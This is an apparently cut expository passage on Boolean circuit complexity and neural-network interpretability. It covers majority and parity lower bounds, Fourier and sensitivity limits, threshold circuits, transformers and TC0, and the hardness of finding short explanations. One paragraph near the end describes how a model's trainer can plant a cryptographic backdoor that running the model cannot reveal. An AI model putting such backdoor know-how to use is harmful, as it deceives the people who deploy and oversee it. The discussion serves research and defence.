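A third layer greatly reduces the number of gates needed. We can divide the 21 inputs into three blocks of seven and give each block a minimum number of inputs that must be on, with the three minimums adding up to 11. There are 48 ways to choose the minimums, and at least 11 inputs are on exactly when the blocks meet all three minimums for at least one choice. "At least $t$ of these seven are on" is an AND of ORs, because it means that every set of $8-t$ inputs in the block contains one that is on. Each choice of minimums therefore takes one AND, and the 48 ANDs can share the same ORs, of which there are at most 381. With the final OR, this makes 430 gates instead of more than 352,000.

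The class AC0 consists of the functions that circuits like this can compute with a fixed number of layers, called the depth, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. Each AND or OR can have any number of inputs, and negating the original inputs doesn't add to the depth or the gate count. Neither parity nor majority is in AC0. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $2^{cn^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates to compute either one, where $c$ is a positive constant that may depend on $d$.

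Tal (2014), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, summarises the argument for parity. If most inputs to a circuit with $m$ gates and depth $d$ are fixed at random, and the fraction left free is below about $1/(\log m)^{d-1}$, the fixed inputs usually determine the output. Parity is never constant while any input is free. So a circuit that computes parity on $n$ inputs must have enough gates that $n/(\log m)^{d-1}$ is less than about one, which gives Håstad's bound.

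Circuits matching the bound were known for parity, but not for majority until 2026. The block method above gives $2^{O(\sqrt{n\log n})}$ gates at depth three, and researchers had repeatedly conjectured that this was optimal. In *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority*, Lecomte and Ramakrishnan (2026) construct circuits with $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ gates. GPT-6 Astra found the construction after they had asked for a better lower bound.

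The new construction checks the total without fixing a number for each block. For example, take nine inputs in three blocks, with 3, 1 and 2 inputs on. These counts leave remainders 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3. Whenever the three remainders are all different, in any order, they add up to 3, so the total is a multiple of 3. To test for other totals, the circuit adds a fixed shift to each count before comparing the remainders.

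A test with $k$ blocks determines the total modulo $k$. Two tests, with $k$ and $k+1$ blocks, determine the total exactly if $k(k+1)$ is greater than $n$, so $k$ can be about $\sqrt n$. We can check that the blocks' remainders all differ by comparing two blocks at a time. Each comparison involves about $2\sqrt n$ inputs, so it is an AND of at most about $2^{2\sqrt n}$ ORs. An input with the right total passes a test with randomly chosen shifts with probability at least $e^{-k}$, so $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ random tests are enough for every such input to pass at least one. A test that fixes the count in every block accepts only about a fraction $k^{-k}$ of the inputs with the right total.

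The same idea works at every fixed depth $d$ and for every symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on how many inputs are on. The number of gates it uses matches Håstad's lower bound, so majority needs $2^{\Theta(n^{1/(d-1)})}$ gates. Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, point out that no symmetric function therefore needs more gates than this, and prove stronger lower bounds for three functions that are not symmetric.

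Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues (2026) report in *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* that the constant in the exponent at depth three is still open. They settle the case where each OR in the bottom layer reads at most three inputs, which takes about $1.28^n$ gates. Without that restriction, an earlier lower bound is roughly $2^{0.849\sqrt n}$ gates, which is only a few hundred for 101 inputs but more than $10^{25}$ for 10,000. This growth is therefore a serious obstacle for neurons with thousands of relevant inputs, but less of one for a neuron with 20.

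### Ruling out a short formula from measurements

In *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) proved that small AND/OR circuits have almost all their Fourier weight at low orders. If a circuit has $m$ gates and depth $d$, and its inputs are fair coin flips, then

$$\sum_{|S|>t}\hat f(S)^2 \le 2m\,2^{-t^{1/d}/20}.$$

The proof again fixes most of the inputs at random, which usually turns a small circuit into a function with only low-order terms. A term with many inputs would typically keep a fair number of them free, so a function with a lot of high-order weight would still have high-order terms afterwards. The original circuit therefore can't have had much high-order weight.

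These constants are too weak for practical use. For an OR of ANDs with 1,000 gates, the bound exceeds 1 for every order up to about 48,000, so it tells us nothing about smaller neurons. Tal proved a sharper form, in which the weight at order $k$ and above is at most

$$2\cdot 2^{-k/O(\log m)^{d-1}}.$$

If a small AND/OR circuit of fixed depth computes a function, the function's Fourier weight above order $k$ falls exponentially with $k$. For majority with very many inputs, this weight falls only as about $0.51/\sqrt k$, so about 5% remains above order 100. All of parity's weight is at order $n$, the number of inputs. Small circuits of fixed depth therefore can't compute either function once $n$ is large.

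For an OR of ANDs, we can get a usable test from the average sensitivity $A$ and the fraction $q$ of settings that turn the output on. Whenever the output is on, choose one AND that is true. Flipping an input outside that AND can't turn the output off, so the number of inputs that would change the output is at most the number in the AND. An AND of $w$ inputs is true on only a fraction $2^{-w}$ of settings, so long ANDs account for few of the settings where the output is on. Averaging over all the ANDs gives $A \le 2q\log_2(m/q)$, where $m$ is now the number of ANDs. So

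$$m \ge q\,2^{A/(2q)}.$$

| Function of 21 inputs | Average sensitivity | Fewest ANDs the test allows | Fewest ANDs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 3.70 | 7 | 352,716 |
| Parity | 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

To apply the test to a network, we flip one randomly chosen input at a time, record how often the output changes, and multiply that frequency by $n$. The test is exact for AND and parity, but it greatly underestimates how many ANDs majority needs. The input settings where the vote is close make majority hard to write exactly, but they have only a limited effect on an average. For 10,001 inputs, the test estimates about $5\times10^{23}$ ANDs, which is too many for a readable list but still far below the true number.

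For deeper circuits, Ravi Boppana proved that average sensitivity is at most $(O(\log m))^{d-1}$, where $m$ is the number of gates and $d$ is the depth. Majority's average sensitivity is about $0.8\sqrt n$, so computing it at depth $d$ takes at least $2^{cn^{1/(2d-2)}}$ gates. This lower bound is again less than the true size.

Passing the test doesn't show that a short formula exists. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) proves that some functions with low average sensitivity have no small constant-depth circuit that approximates them well. Filmus and Minzer's decision lists approximate such functions, but the conditions in those lists can be very long.

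The formulas above also assume that each input is a fair coin flip. Furst, Jackson and Smith extended the 1993 method to independent inputs with unequal probabilities, and *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026) studies correlated inputs. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) uses Tal's bound in random hypergraphs whose edges are almost always present. But when independent inputs are rarely on, majority may not need a formula, because always answering "off" is almost always right.

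### Is counting already readable?

"At least 11 of 21" is much easier to understand than 352,716 ANDs or a circuit of 430 gates. On this view, the exponential bounds apply to descriptions that don't use counting as a basic operation, and are weak evidence about whether people can understand the neuron. *Fooling intersections of low-weight halfspaces* (2017) calls unweighted counting rules "arguably the simplest and most natural" threshold functions. Gurumukhani and colleagues likewise treat majority as a basic operation with a simple description.

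The objection is right about majority, and it applies to parity too, since "an odd number of inputs are on" is just as short. Readable descriptions of neural networks should therefore allow counting gates alongside AND and OR. Even without counting gates, each individual decision of the 21-input majority has a short explanation, because listing 11 inputs that match the output is enough to prove it.

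A counting rule such as "at least 11 of these 21 signs of legal writing" is a useful description, but if the 21 features have nothing obvious in common, we have to remember the whole list. A trained neuron also weights its inputs differently, so it doesn't simply count them.

### Neurons with uneven weights

Some neurons with uneven weights have short rules. Suppose a neuron's five inputs have weights 4.13, 3.37, 0.91, 1.08 and 1.02, and its cutoff is 6.8. Rounding the weights to 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the cutoff to 7 doesn't change the output for any of the 32 input settings. The rule is "the first input, and either the second or all of the last three". Dropping the last three inputs leaves "the first and the second", which is wrong on only one setting.

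Dropping inputs works well when the weights fall off steeply. If 20 inputs have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, the seven inputs with the largest weights determine the output on at least 127 of every 128 settings. Dropping inputs works badly when the weights are equal. If we drop half the inputs of a large majority and take the majority of the rest, the answer changes on about a quarter of settings. To get the same answer on 90% of settings, we have to keep about 90% of the inputs.

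In *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2009) show that every threshold function with average sensitivity $A$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of input settings, with a threshold function that uses only $A^2\cdot\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ inputs. They handle the few largest weights separately and estimate the rest of the weighted sum from a random sample of the other inputs, where inputs with larger weights are more likely to be drawn. For majority, $A^2$ is about $0.64n$, so the theorem gives no real saving.

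Rounding has limits too if we want every output to stay the same. Consider this rule for 20 inputs:

$$x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } (x_4 \text{ or } \dots (x_{19}\text{ and }x_{20})))).$$

This rule is a threshold function, but each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights at least two places after it. The smallest integer weights that satisfy this are the Fibonacci numbers, so the largest weight is at least 6,765. Yet the rule has only ten terms when written as an OR of ANDs. Majority needs only weights of 1, but its OR of ANDs has an enormous number of terms. A threshold function can therefore have large weights without having a long logical description, and vice versa.

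The worst threshold functions need much larger weights, on the order of $n\log n$ bits each, which is always enough for any threshold function. *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs* (Håstad, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that reduces any integer weights to $O(n^2)$ bits without changing the function. But checking whether two lists of weights define the same function is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. One difficulty is that a tiny change to a weight affects the output only if some setting of the inputs makes the rest of the sum balance exactly, and such a setting can be very hard to find.

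### Accepting some errors

If we allow a small fraction of errors, much smaller weights are enough. Diakonikolas and Servedio bound them by $n^{3/2}$ times a factor that depends only on the error rate $\varepsilon$. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* improves this to

$$\sqrt n\,(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

For a fixed error rate, the weights thus need to grow only as $\sqrt n$. They must still depend on $\varepsilon$, because an error rate below $2^{-n}$ allows no wrong settings and so again requires the exponentially large weights.

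Accepting errors also shortens AND/OR formulas for majority. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, shows that computing majority correctly on all but a fixed fraction of inputs takes $2^{\Theta(n^{1/(2d-2)})}$ gates at depth $d$. The exponent grows as $\sqrt n$ at depth two and as $n^{1/4}$ at depth three. Average sensitivity gave the same growth as a lower bound for exact circuits, so for majority it correctly indicates the size of an approximate formula.

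At depth two, the method takes an OR of many ANDs of randomly chosen inputs. When slightly more than half of the inputs are on, each AND becomes noticeably more likely to be true, and the OR amplifies the difference. But the formulas are still long. For 101 inputs, a formula with about 700 ANDs of ten random draws each is right on fewer than 75% of input settings. Using 30 draws per AND raises this to about 88%, but requires over 700 million ANDs.

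Allowing errors shrinks the formula less for parity. Blais and Tan show that an OR of $2^{(1-2\varepsilon)n}$ ANDs can compute the parity of $n$ inputs with errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings, and that any OR of ANDs with this error rate must include an AND of at least $(1-2\varepsilon)n$ inputs. For 100 inputs and a 10% error rate, that is at least 80 inputs.

A short formula for majority has to accept many errors. Tal gives a new proof that, over a wide range of sizes, a circuit with $m$ gates and depth $d$ agrees with majority on at most a fraction

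$$\frac12 + \frac{O(\log^{d-1}m)}{\sqrt n}$$

of settings. Simply copying one input already achieves about $1/2 + 0.4/\sqrt n$, which is 54% for 101 inputs. For large $n$, a fixed-depth formula of moderate size can therefore do only slightly better than chance, while a single threshold gate is always right.

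## Two and more layers of threshold neurons

A single threshold gate can replace a very large AND/OR formula for majority. Networks with two or more layers of threshold gates can compute much more, and the limits on a single neuron's Fourier expansion no longer apply to them.

### Parity in two layers

No single threshold gate computes parity, but two layers are enough. For $n$ inputs, let the first layer have $n$ gates, where gate $T_k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ inputs are on. The output gate adds these with alternating signs,

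$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \dots,$$

and compares the total with 1/2. If exactly $s$ inputs are on, the first $s$ gates output 1 and the rest output 0. The total is therefore 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when $s$ is even, which is parity.

Each gate is a counting rule that is easy to read. Together, the gates compute parity, which has all of its squared Fourier weight at order $n$. The table compares the limits for one gate with the values for parity, both with 100 fair coin flips as inputs.

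| Measure | One threshold gate | Parity, from 101 gates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight at orders 0 and 1 | at least 50% | 0% |
| Average sensitivity | at most 7.96 | 100 |
| Noise sensitivity at 1% | at most 8% | 43% |

A weaker limit remains, which depends on the number of gates. Flipping an input can change the output only if it changes at least one first-layer gate. The average sensitivity of the whole network is therefore at most the sum of the first-layer gates' average sensitivities, which is at most $s\sqrt n$ for $s$ gates. For 100 inputs, parity needs at least 13 first-layer gates, since 12 gates could reach an average sensitivity of only 95.5. If we measure an average sensitivity of $A$ in a trained network of threshold neurons, its first layer must have at least $A/\sqrt n$ neurons.

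*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound for deeper networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $s$ neurons in $d$ layers, the average sensitivity is at most about

$$s^{1-1/d}\,n^{1-1/(2d)}.$$

The theorem requires weights no larger than a power of $n$ and a clear gap between the outputs for "on" and "off". It implies that computing parity takes at least about $\sqrt n$ neurons with two layers and at least about $n^{1/4}$ with three. The lower bound on size that follows from a high average sensitivity therefore gets weaker as networks get deeper.

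Neurons with graded outputs can also reduce the number of connections a network needs. In the construction above, every first-layer gate reads all 100 inputs, so the network has 10,100 connections, including those to the output. The sigmoid paper adds a neuron that computes a graded version of the total, and the counting neurons each read that one value instead. The network then has three layers and about 300 connections. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can't do this, because they need more than a constant times $n$ connections to compute parity. The added neuron's output is almost perfectly additive, and all the nonlinearity comes later, so a first-order share measured at that neuron would be close to 1 even though the network computes parity.

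### Inner product: easy in three layers, hard in two

The inner-product function takes $n$ pairs of inputs, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and outputs 1 if an odd number of pairs have both inputs on. A three-layer network can compute it with $n$ ANDs followed by the parity network, using $2n+1$ gates in total.

Two layers of majority gates need exponentially many. András Hajnal and colleagues proved this in 1993, and the proof uses only ideas from earlier sections. Suppose the output gate takes a majority vote of $s$ first-layer gates $g_1,\dots,g_s$, and let $f$ be the result, with every output written as $\pm1$. Since $f$ has the same sign as the vote total, which is a non-zero integer, $f\cdot(g_1+\dots+g_s)$ is always at least 1. Averaging over all inputs shows that some gate satisfies

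$$\mathbb{E}[f g_i] \ge \frac1s.$$

So at least one first-layer gate must have a correlation of $1/s$ or more with the final answer.

We can write the inner product as a table with one row for each setting of $x$ and one column for each setting of $y$. Each row is the parity of the inputs in $y$ that $x$ selects, so the rows are the Fourier basis functions. These are orthogonal, so the sum of any $a$ rows has squared length $a2^n$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, if we multiply the entries of this sum by any pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s and add the results, we get at most $2^n\sqrt a$.

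Suppose that a first-layer gate gives all its inputs equal weight, though it may ignore or negate some of them. Its output then depends on $x$ only through a count, which has at most $n+1$ possible values. The rows fall into that many groups, and within each group the gate produces the same pattern of $\pm1$ across the columns. Adding the bounds for the groups and dividing by the $4^n$ entries in the table gives

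$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f g_i]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{2^n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac{2^{n/2}}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

For 100 pairs, that is more than $10^{14}$ gates, compared with 201 in three layers. For 30 pairs, the bound is nearly 6,000 first-layer gates, about twice the width of an MLP in GPT-2 Small, while 61 gates are enough in three layers. The argument also works for unequal integer weights of moderate size, since the weighted count still takes few values. According to the sigmoid paper, the known lower bounds for two layers of majority gates also apply to sigmoid networks with moderate weights and a clear output gap.

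The inner product function has a simple description, which is to count the pairs with both inputs on and say whether the number is odd. Its Fourier expansion doesn't show this simplicity. With outputs written as $\pm1$, all $4^n$ coefficients have the same size, $2^{-n}$, so the function is bent and a search for large terms would find nothing. The average sensitivity is $n$, the same as for a typical random function of $2n$ inputs.

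These results depend heavily on the size of the weights. The proof fails if both layers can have arbitrary weights, because a weighted sum can then take a different value for every setting of $x$. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites a lower bound for the inner product that holds for threshold circuits of any depth with any weights, but the bound grows only linearly with $n$.

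Even when two features each have a short two-layer description, their conjunction may also not have a short one of the same form. *UPP$^{\text{cc}}$ is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) constructs a function that a threshold gate can compute from a polynomial number of two-input ANDs. But the AND of two copies of this function, each with its own inputs, needs $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ gates in a network with majority gates in the first layer and a threshold gate on top. If a third layer is allowed, one more gate can combine the outputs of the two copies.

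### TC0 and transformers

TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in $n$. It contains all of AC0, as well as majority, parity and inner product.

In the blog post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow describes TC0 as a rough model of neural networks. One commenter objected that each new generation of language models has more layers, so the depth isn't constant. Fortnow replied that asymptotic theory is hard to match with real systems.

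William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 contains every yes/no function that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass, if it stores each number using on the order of $\log n$ bits. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the input, not the number of features. The main step is showing that threshold circuits can carry out attention, which requires adding, multiplying and dividing numbers from up to $n$ tokens. In 2024, David Chiang extended the result to numbers whose length in bits grows as a power of $n$.

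These theorems set upper limits on what a transformer can compute, so they don't imply that a trained one computes anything complicated. They also cover only a single pass, and a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back runs another pass for each new token. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer with polynomially many such steps can compute every function computable in polynomial time.

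ReLU networks can do everything that threshold circuits can, with about twice as many neurons. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, show this with the function

$$\text{ReLU}(z+1) - \text{ReLU}(z),$$

which is 1 when the integer $z$ is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. If $z$ is a weighted sum minus its cutoff, two ReLU neurons compute a threshold gate exactly.

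### How little the lower bounds prove

Most functions have no small threshold circuit, and Chow's argument gives a quick proof for two layers. Once we have chosen the $s$ first-layer gates, the average output and its average product with each of these gates determine the function. Each of these $s+1$ averages can take at most $2^n+1$ values. The Chow parameters limit the choices for the first layer in the same way, so networks of this size can compute at most

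$$(2^n+1)^{(n+2)s+1}$$

functions. With 100 inputs, nearly every Boolean function therefore needs more than $10^{26}$ gates. It is much harder to prove that any particular function needs many. The table lists the main bounds for circuits with arbitrary weights, leaving out powers of $\log n$.

| Date | Layers | Lower bound | How hard the function is to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | two | $n^{1.5}$ gates and $n^{2.5}$ wires | polynomial time |
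| 2016 | two | $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates | in E^NP |
| March 2026 | two | $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates | in E^NP |
| August 2026 | two | $n^3$ wires | in E^NP |
| September 2026 | two | $n^{3.5}$ wires and $n^{2.5}$ gates | in E^NP |
| 2016 | three, with majority on top | $n^{1.5}$ gates | polynomial time |

E^NP contains the functions that an algorithm can compute in time $2^{O(n)}$ if it gets instant answers to any problem in NP. Some of these functions are extremely hard to compute, yet nobody has shown that any function in E^NP needs more than polynomially many threshold gates, even in a two-layer circuit. According to Fortnow's post, we also can't rule out that every problem in NEXP, another class that contains extremely hard problems, has small constant-depth threshold circuits.

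Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the bounds for functions that take polynomial time. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves the March 2026 bound using Williams's 2010 method for turning algorithms that analyse circuits into lower bounds. If every function in E^NP had small circuits of some type, an algorithm could guess a circuit that describes a long computation and then check it. If the algorithm could also analyse such circuits slightly faster than by trying every input, it would finish some computations faster than known theorems allow.

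The analysis algorithm of Chen and colleagues leaves a small number of inputs free, about $n^\delta$, and tries every setting of the others. Most threshold gates then become constant. A gate stays undecided with probability only about $n^\delta/\sqrt n$, for much the same reason that its average sensitivity is at most $\sqrt n$. Out of $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates, slightly fewer than $n^2$ are left, which is few enough for the earlier methods. Each setting of the fixed inputs leaves a different circuit, but Chen and colleagues show that a fairly short list of polynomials covers all of these circuits, so their algorithm can compute the answers in advance and look them up.

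*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR* (Nag, 2026) applies the same framework to wires instead of gates. Its bound is also stronger because it rules out approximation. No two-layer threshold circuit with fewer than about $n^3$ wires agrees with a certain function in E^NP on noticeably more than half of all inputs. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich complained that the first version was extremely hard to read and didn't credit Chen, Tal and Wang in its abstract. Nag fixed both problems in a revision, added a computer-checked proof of one of the main theorems, and announced the follow-up result with $n^{3.5}$ wires.

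This could change quickly. Aaronson's November 25 blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes several AI-generated lower bounds that complexity theorists had not expected to see for decades, including one for matrix multiplication. The proof of the matrix multiplication bound also contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the number of two-input gates needed for element distinctness grows slightly faster than linearly, whereas earlier Boolean-circuit bounds for problems of this kind were linear. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to Boolean circuits. Counting the active inputs among $m$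 takes only about $m$ two-input gates, so element distinctness also needs slightly more than linearly many wires in majority circuits of any depth. That is still far from a superpolynomial bound, and none of the theoretical computer science titles in the October *OpenAI Math Collection* concerns the size of threshold circuits.

### Depth and exact outputs

We can prove a strong result about depth if the network has to output exact real numbers. Krishnan and Mossel consider the function

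$$P(x) = \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}\sqrt{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$th prime. With three inputs, its eight values are the square roots of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30. A ReLU network with $n+1$ layers and a constant number of neurons per layer can compute it by multiplying in one factor at a time.

For a given input, the output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and its starting input is on, and nothing otherwise. All the outputs are therefore sums of the same fixed numbers, one for each path. The $2^n$ values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero, so it takes at least $2^n$ paths to produce them. A network with $d$ layers of width $w$ has on the order of $w^d$ paths, so $w^d$ must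 grow at least as fast as $2^n$. With 100 inputs and ten layers, the width must be around 1,000.

However, the bound no longer holds once we round the output, because a small threshold circuit of constant depth can compute polynomially many of the output's digits. Real networks have finite precision, so this theorem doesn't restrict them. It also doesn't show that $P$ is hard to understand, since the logarithm of $P$ is a weighted sum of the inputs.

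Krishnan and Mossel show why a similar theorem for on/off outputs would be much harder to prove. Two ReLU neurons can replace any threshold gate, so ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial width can compute every function in TC0. If we proved that polynomial-width ReLU networks need depth that grows with $n$ to compute some explicit on/off function, we would also have proved that the function lies outside TC0, which would solve the open problem for threshold circuits.

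### Natural proofs and circuits that look random

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave one reason for this difficulty. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that no Boolean function computed by a small circuit of some type has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a noticeable fraction of all Boolean functions have the property and an algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the truth table.

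For example, most functions have an average sensitivity close to $n/2$, and we can calculate average sensitivity quickly from a truth table. A single threshold gate has average sensitivity at most $\sqrt n$, so the property "average sensitivity is at least $n/4$" gives a natural proof that most functions are not single threshold gates, once $n$ is large enough that $\sqrt n$ is less than $n/4$. This property can't give a lower bound for TC0, because parity is in TC0 and has the property too.

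Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every other natural property must also fail for TC0. A pseudorandom function is a function chosen with a secret key, such that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish it from a completely random function by trying inputs. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates in TC0. One of them is based on

$$F(x) = g^{\,a_0\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}a_i} \bmod p,$$

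where the numbers $a_0,\dots,a_n$ are the key. If the function is secure, a natural property that excludes small threshold circuits would provide a way to recognise it as non-random, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning applies to Fourier measurements. For a random on/off function of 100 inputs, the average sensitivity is almost exactly 50, the first-order share is about $10^{-28}$, and a typical coefficient has size about $10^{-15}$. Estimating these quantities for a secure pseudorandom function from a feasible number of inputs would give the same results to within sampling error, and a Goldreich–Levin search would return no large terms. But the formula and 101 secret numbers describe the pseudorandom function completely, so a flat Fourier spectrum isn't evidence that a network has no short description.

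Interpretability researchers also have the network's weights, which the theorem doesn't account for. In a straightforward circuit for $F$, we could read the key from the weights. The argument also assumes the cryptography is secure. Aaronson expects AI systems to find algorithms that break some of the cryptosystems now in use. Naor and Reingold's candidates depend on number-theoretic problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In 2012, Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen constructed others from lattice problems, which have no known quantum attack.

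### Trained networks prefer low sensitivity

The theorems above concern what some small circuit could compute. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce a pseudorandom function by accident, and several experiments suggest that it tends to produce functions with much lower sensitivity.

Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs on Boolean functions in 2023. Transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than random LSTMs. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive ones. On sparse functions, which depend on only a few of their inputs, transformers generalised almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

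A function of $k$ relevant inputs has an average sensitivity of at most $k$, whatever the total number of inputs $n$. For example, the parity of four out of 40 inputs has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with about 20 for a random function. This parity has no first-order terms, so a network can have low sensitivity without being near-linear. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that standard networks can learn such sparse parities by gradient descent, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. The networks seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

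In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation for the transformer results. They proved that transformers whose output depends sensitively on many parts of a long input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. After a small change to the weights, the transformer no longer computes the same sensitive function, so training rarely finds such weights or stays at them. This would explain why transformers have trouble learning the parity of a long input, even though the architecture can represent it.

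Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues tested the idea on more realistic data in the same year. On image and language tasks, they found that transformers were less sensitive to random changes in individual parts of the input than several other architectures, including LSTMs and convolutional networks. Lower sensitivity also correlated with greater robustness. But the preference for simple functions isn't equally strong in all trained networks. Demyanenko and colleagues found that the average interaction order varies with network size.

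A bias toward low sensitivity makes it more plausible that trained networks have readable descriptions, such as Filmus and Minzer's decision lists. However, the experiments measured sensitivity to tokens, image patches or artificial bits, so they don't establish how sensitive one feature in a large language model is to the thousands of features before it.

An average can also miss a rare condition. If all inputs are fair coin flips, a trigger that requires 20 particular inputs to be on adds at most 0.00004 to the average sensitivity. Someone could plant such a trigger deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who trains a model can use cryptography to insert a backdoor that nobody can efficiently find by running the model. In some simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from people who can read the weights. Ordinary training's preference for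 low sensitivity doesn't protect against deliberately planted backdoors.

### Finding a short description

A short description of a network may be hard to find even if one exists. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey problems of this kind in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, such as deciding whether any small circuit computes a given truth table. They report that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary polynomial-size circuits from examples. More restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Finding a short description of a network whose weights we know is also a different problem from learning a circuit from examples.

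A single decision by one threshold neuron is easy to explain. The explanation is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the cutoff is 6, and all four inputs are on. Because the weights are positive, the worst case is that all the other inputs are off, so we choose the inputs with the largest weights first. The inputs with weights 5 and 3 are enough. Sorting the weights works for every threshold neuron, once we allow for negative weights and inputs that are off.

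With two layers, the same problem becomes intractable in general. The standard hard problem 3SAT asks whether any setting of the variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". One threshold gate can check this clause by testing whether

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 0.$$

If the first layer has one threshold gate computing each clause and the output gate is an AND, the network switches on exactly when all the clauses are true. The explanation "this network is always off" is short, but checking it means showing that no input makes all the clauses true, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do in every case unless P = NP.

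Large weights can make even three gates hard to analyse. Suppose one gate tests whether a weighted sum is at least $t$, another tests whether it is at most $t$, and a third takes the AND of the two. The output is on only when the weights of the active inputs add up to exactly $t$, so deciding whether any input turns it on is the Subset Sum problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes an algorithm that solves this problem in $O(2^{0.49n})$ steps. The difficulty is less of a concern in trained networks, because the problem is easy when the weights have only a few digits.

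Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is easy to find a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output of a single neuron. For multilayer networks, the same problem is complete for a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the problem remains hard in the worst case when the set has to determine the output only with high probability. Even finding a set of roughly the smallest possible size is then NP-hard. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that most versions of the search for small circuits inside a network are also intractable, including many that accept approximate answers, though some more modest questions have efficient algorithms.

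These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network. But features for cars or legal writing have little in common with hard 3SAT formulas, and heuristics often work well on the cases that arise in practice.

### Results that relied on the exponential-time hypothesis

Researchers used to make stronger statements about running time by assuming the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that solving 3SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and takes about

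$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The strong exponential-time hypothesis (SETH), a more demanding version, is therefore false as well.

The basic hardness results for explanations need only P ≠ NP or similar assumptions, not ETH. But claims that analysing a two-layer network takes $2^{cn}$ steps are no longer justified if they relied on ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover slightly weaker versions by instead assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The network built from clauses above is about as large as the formula, so the same limit applies to deciding whether the network is always off.

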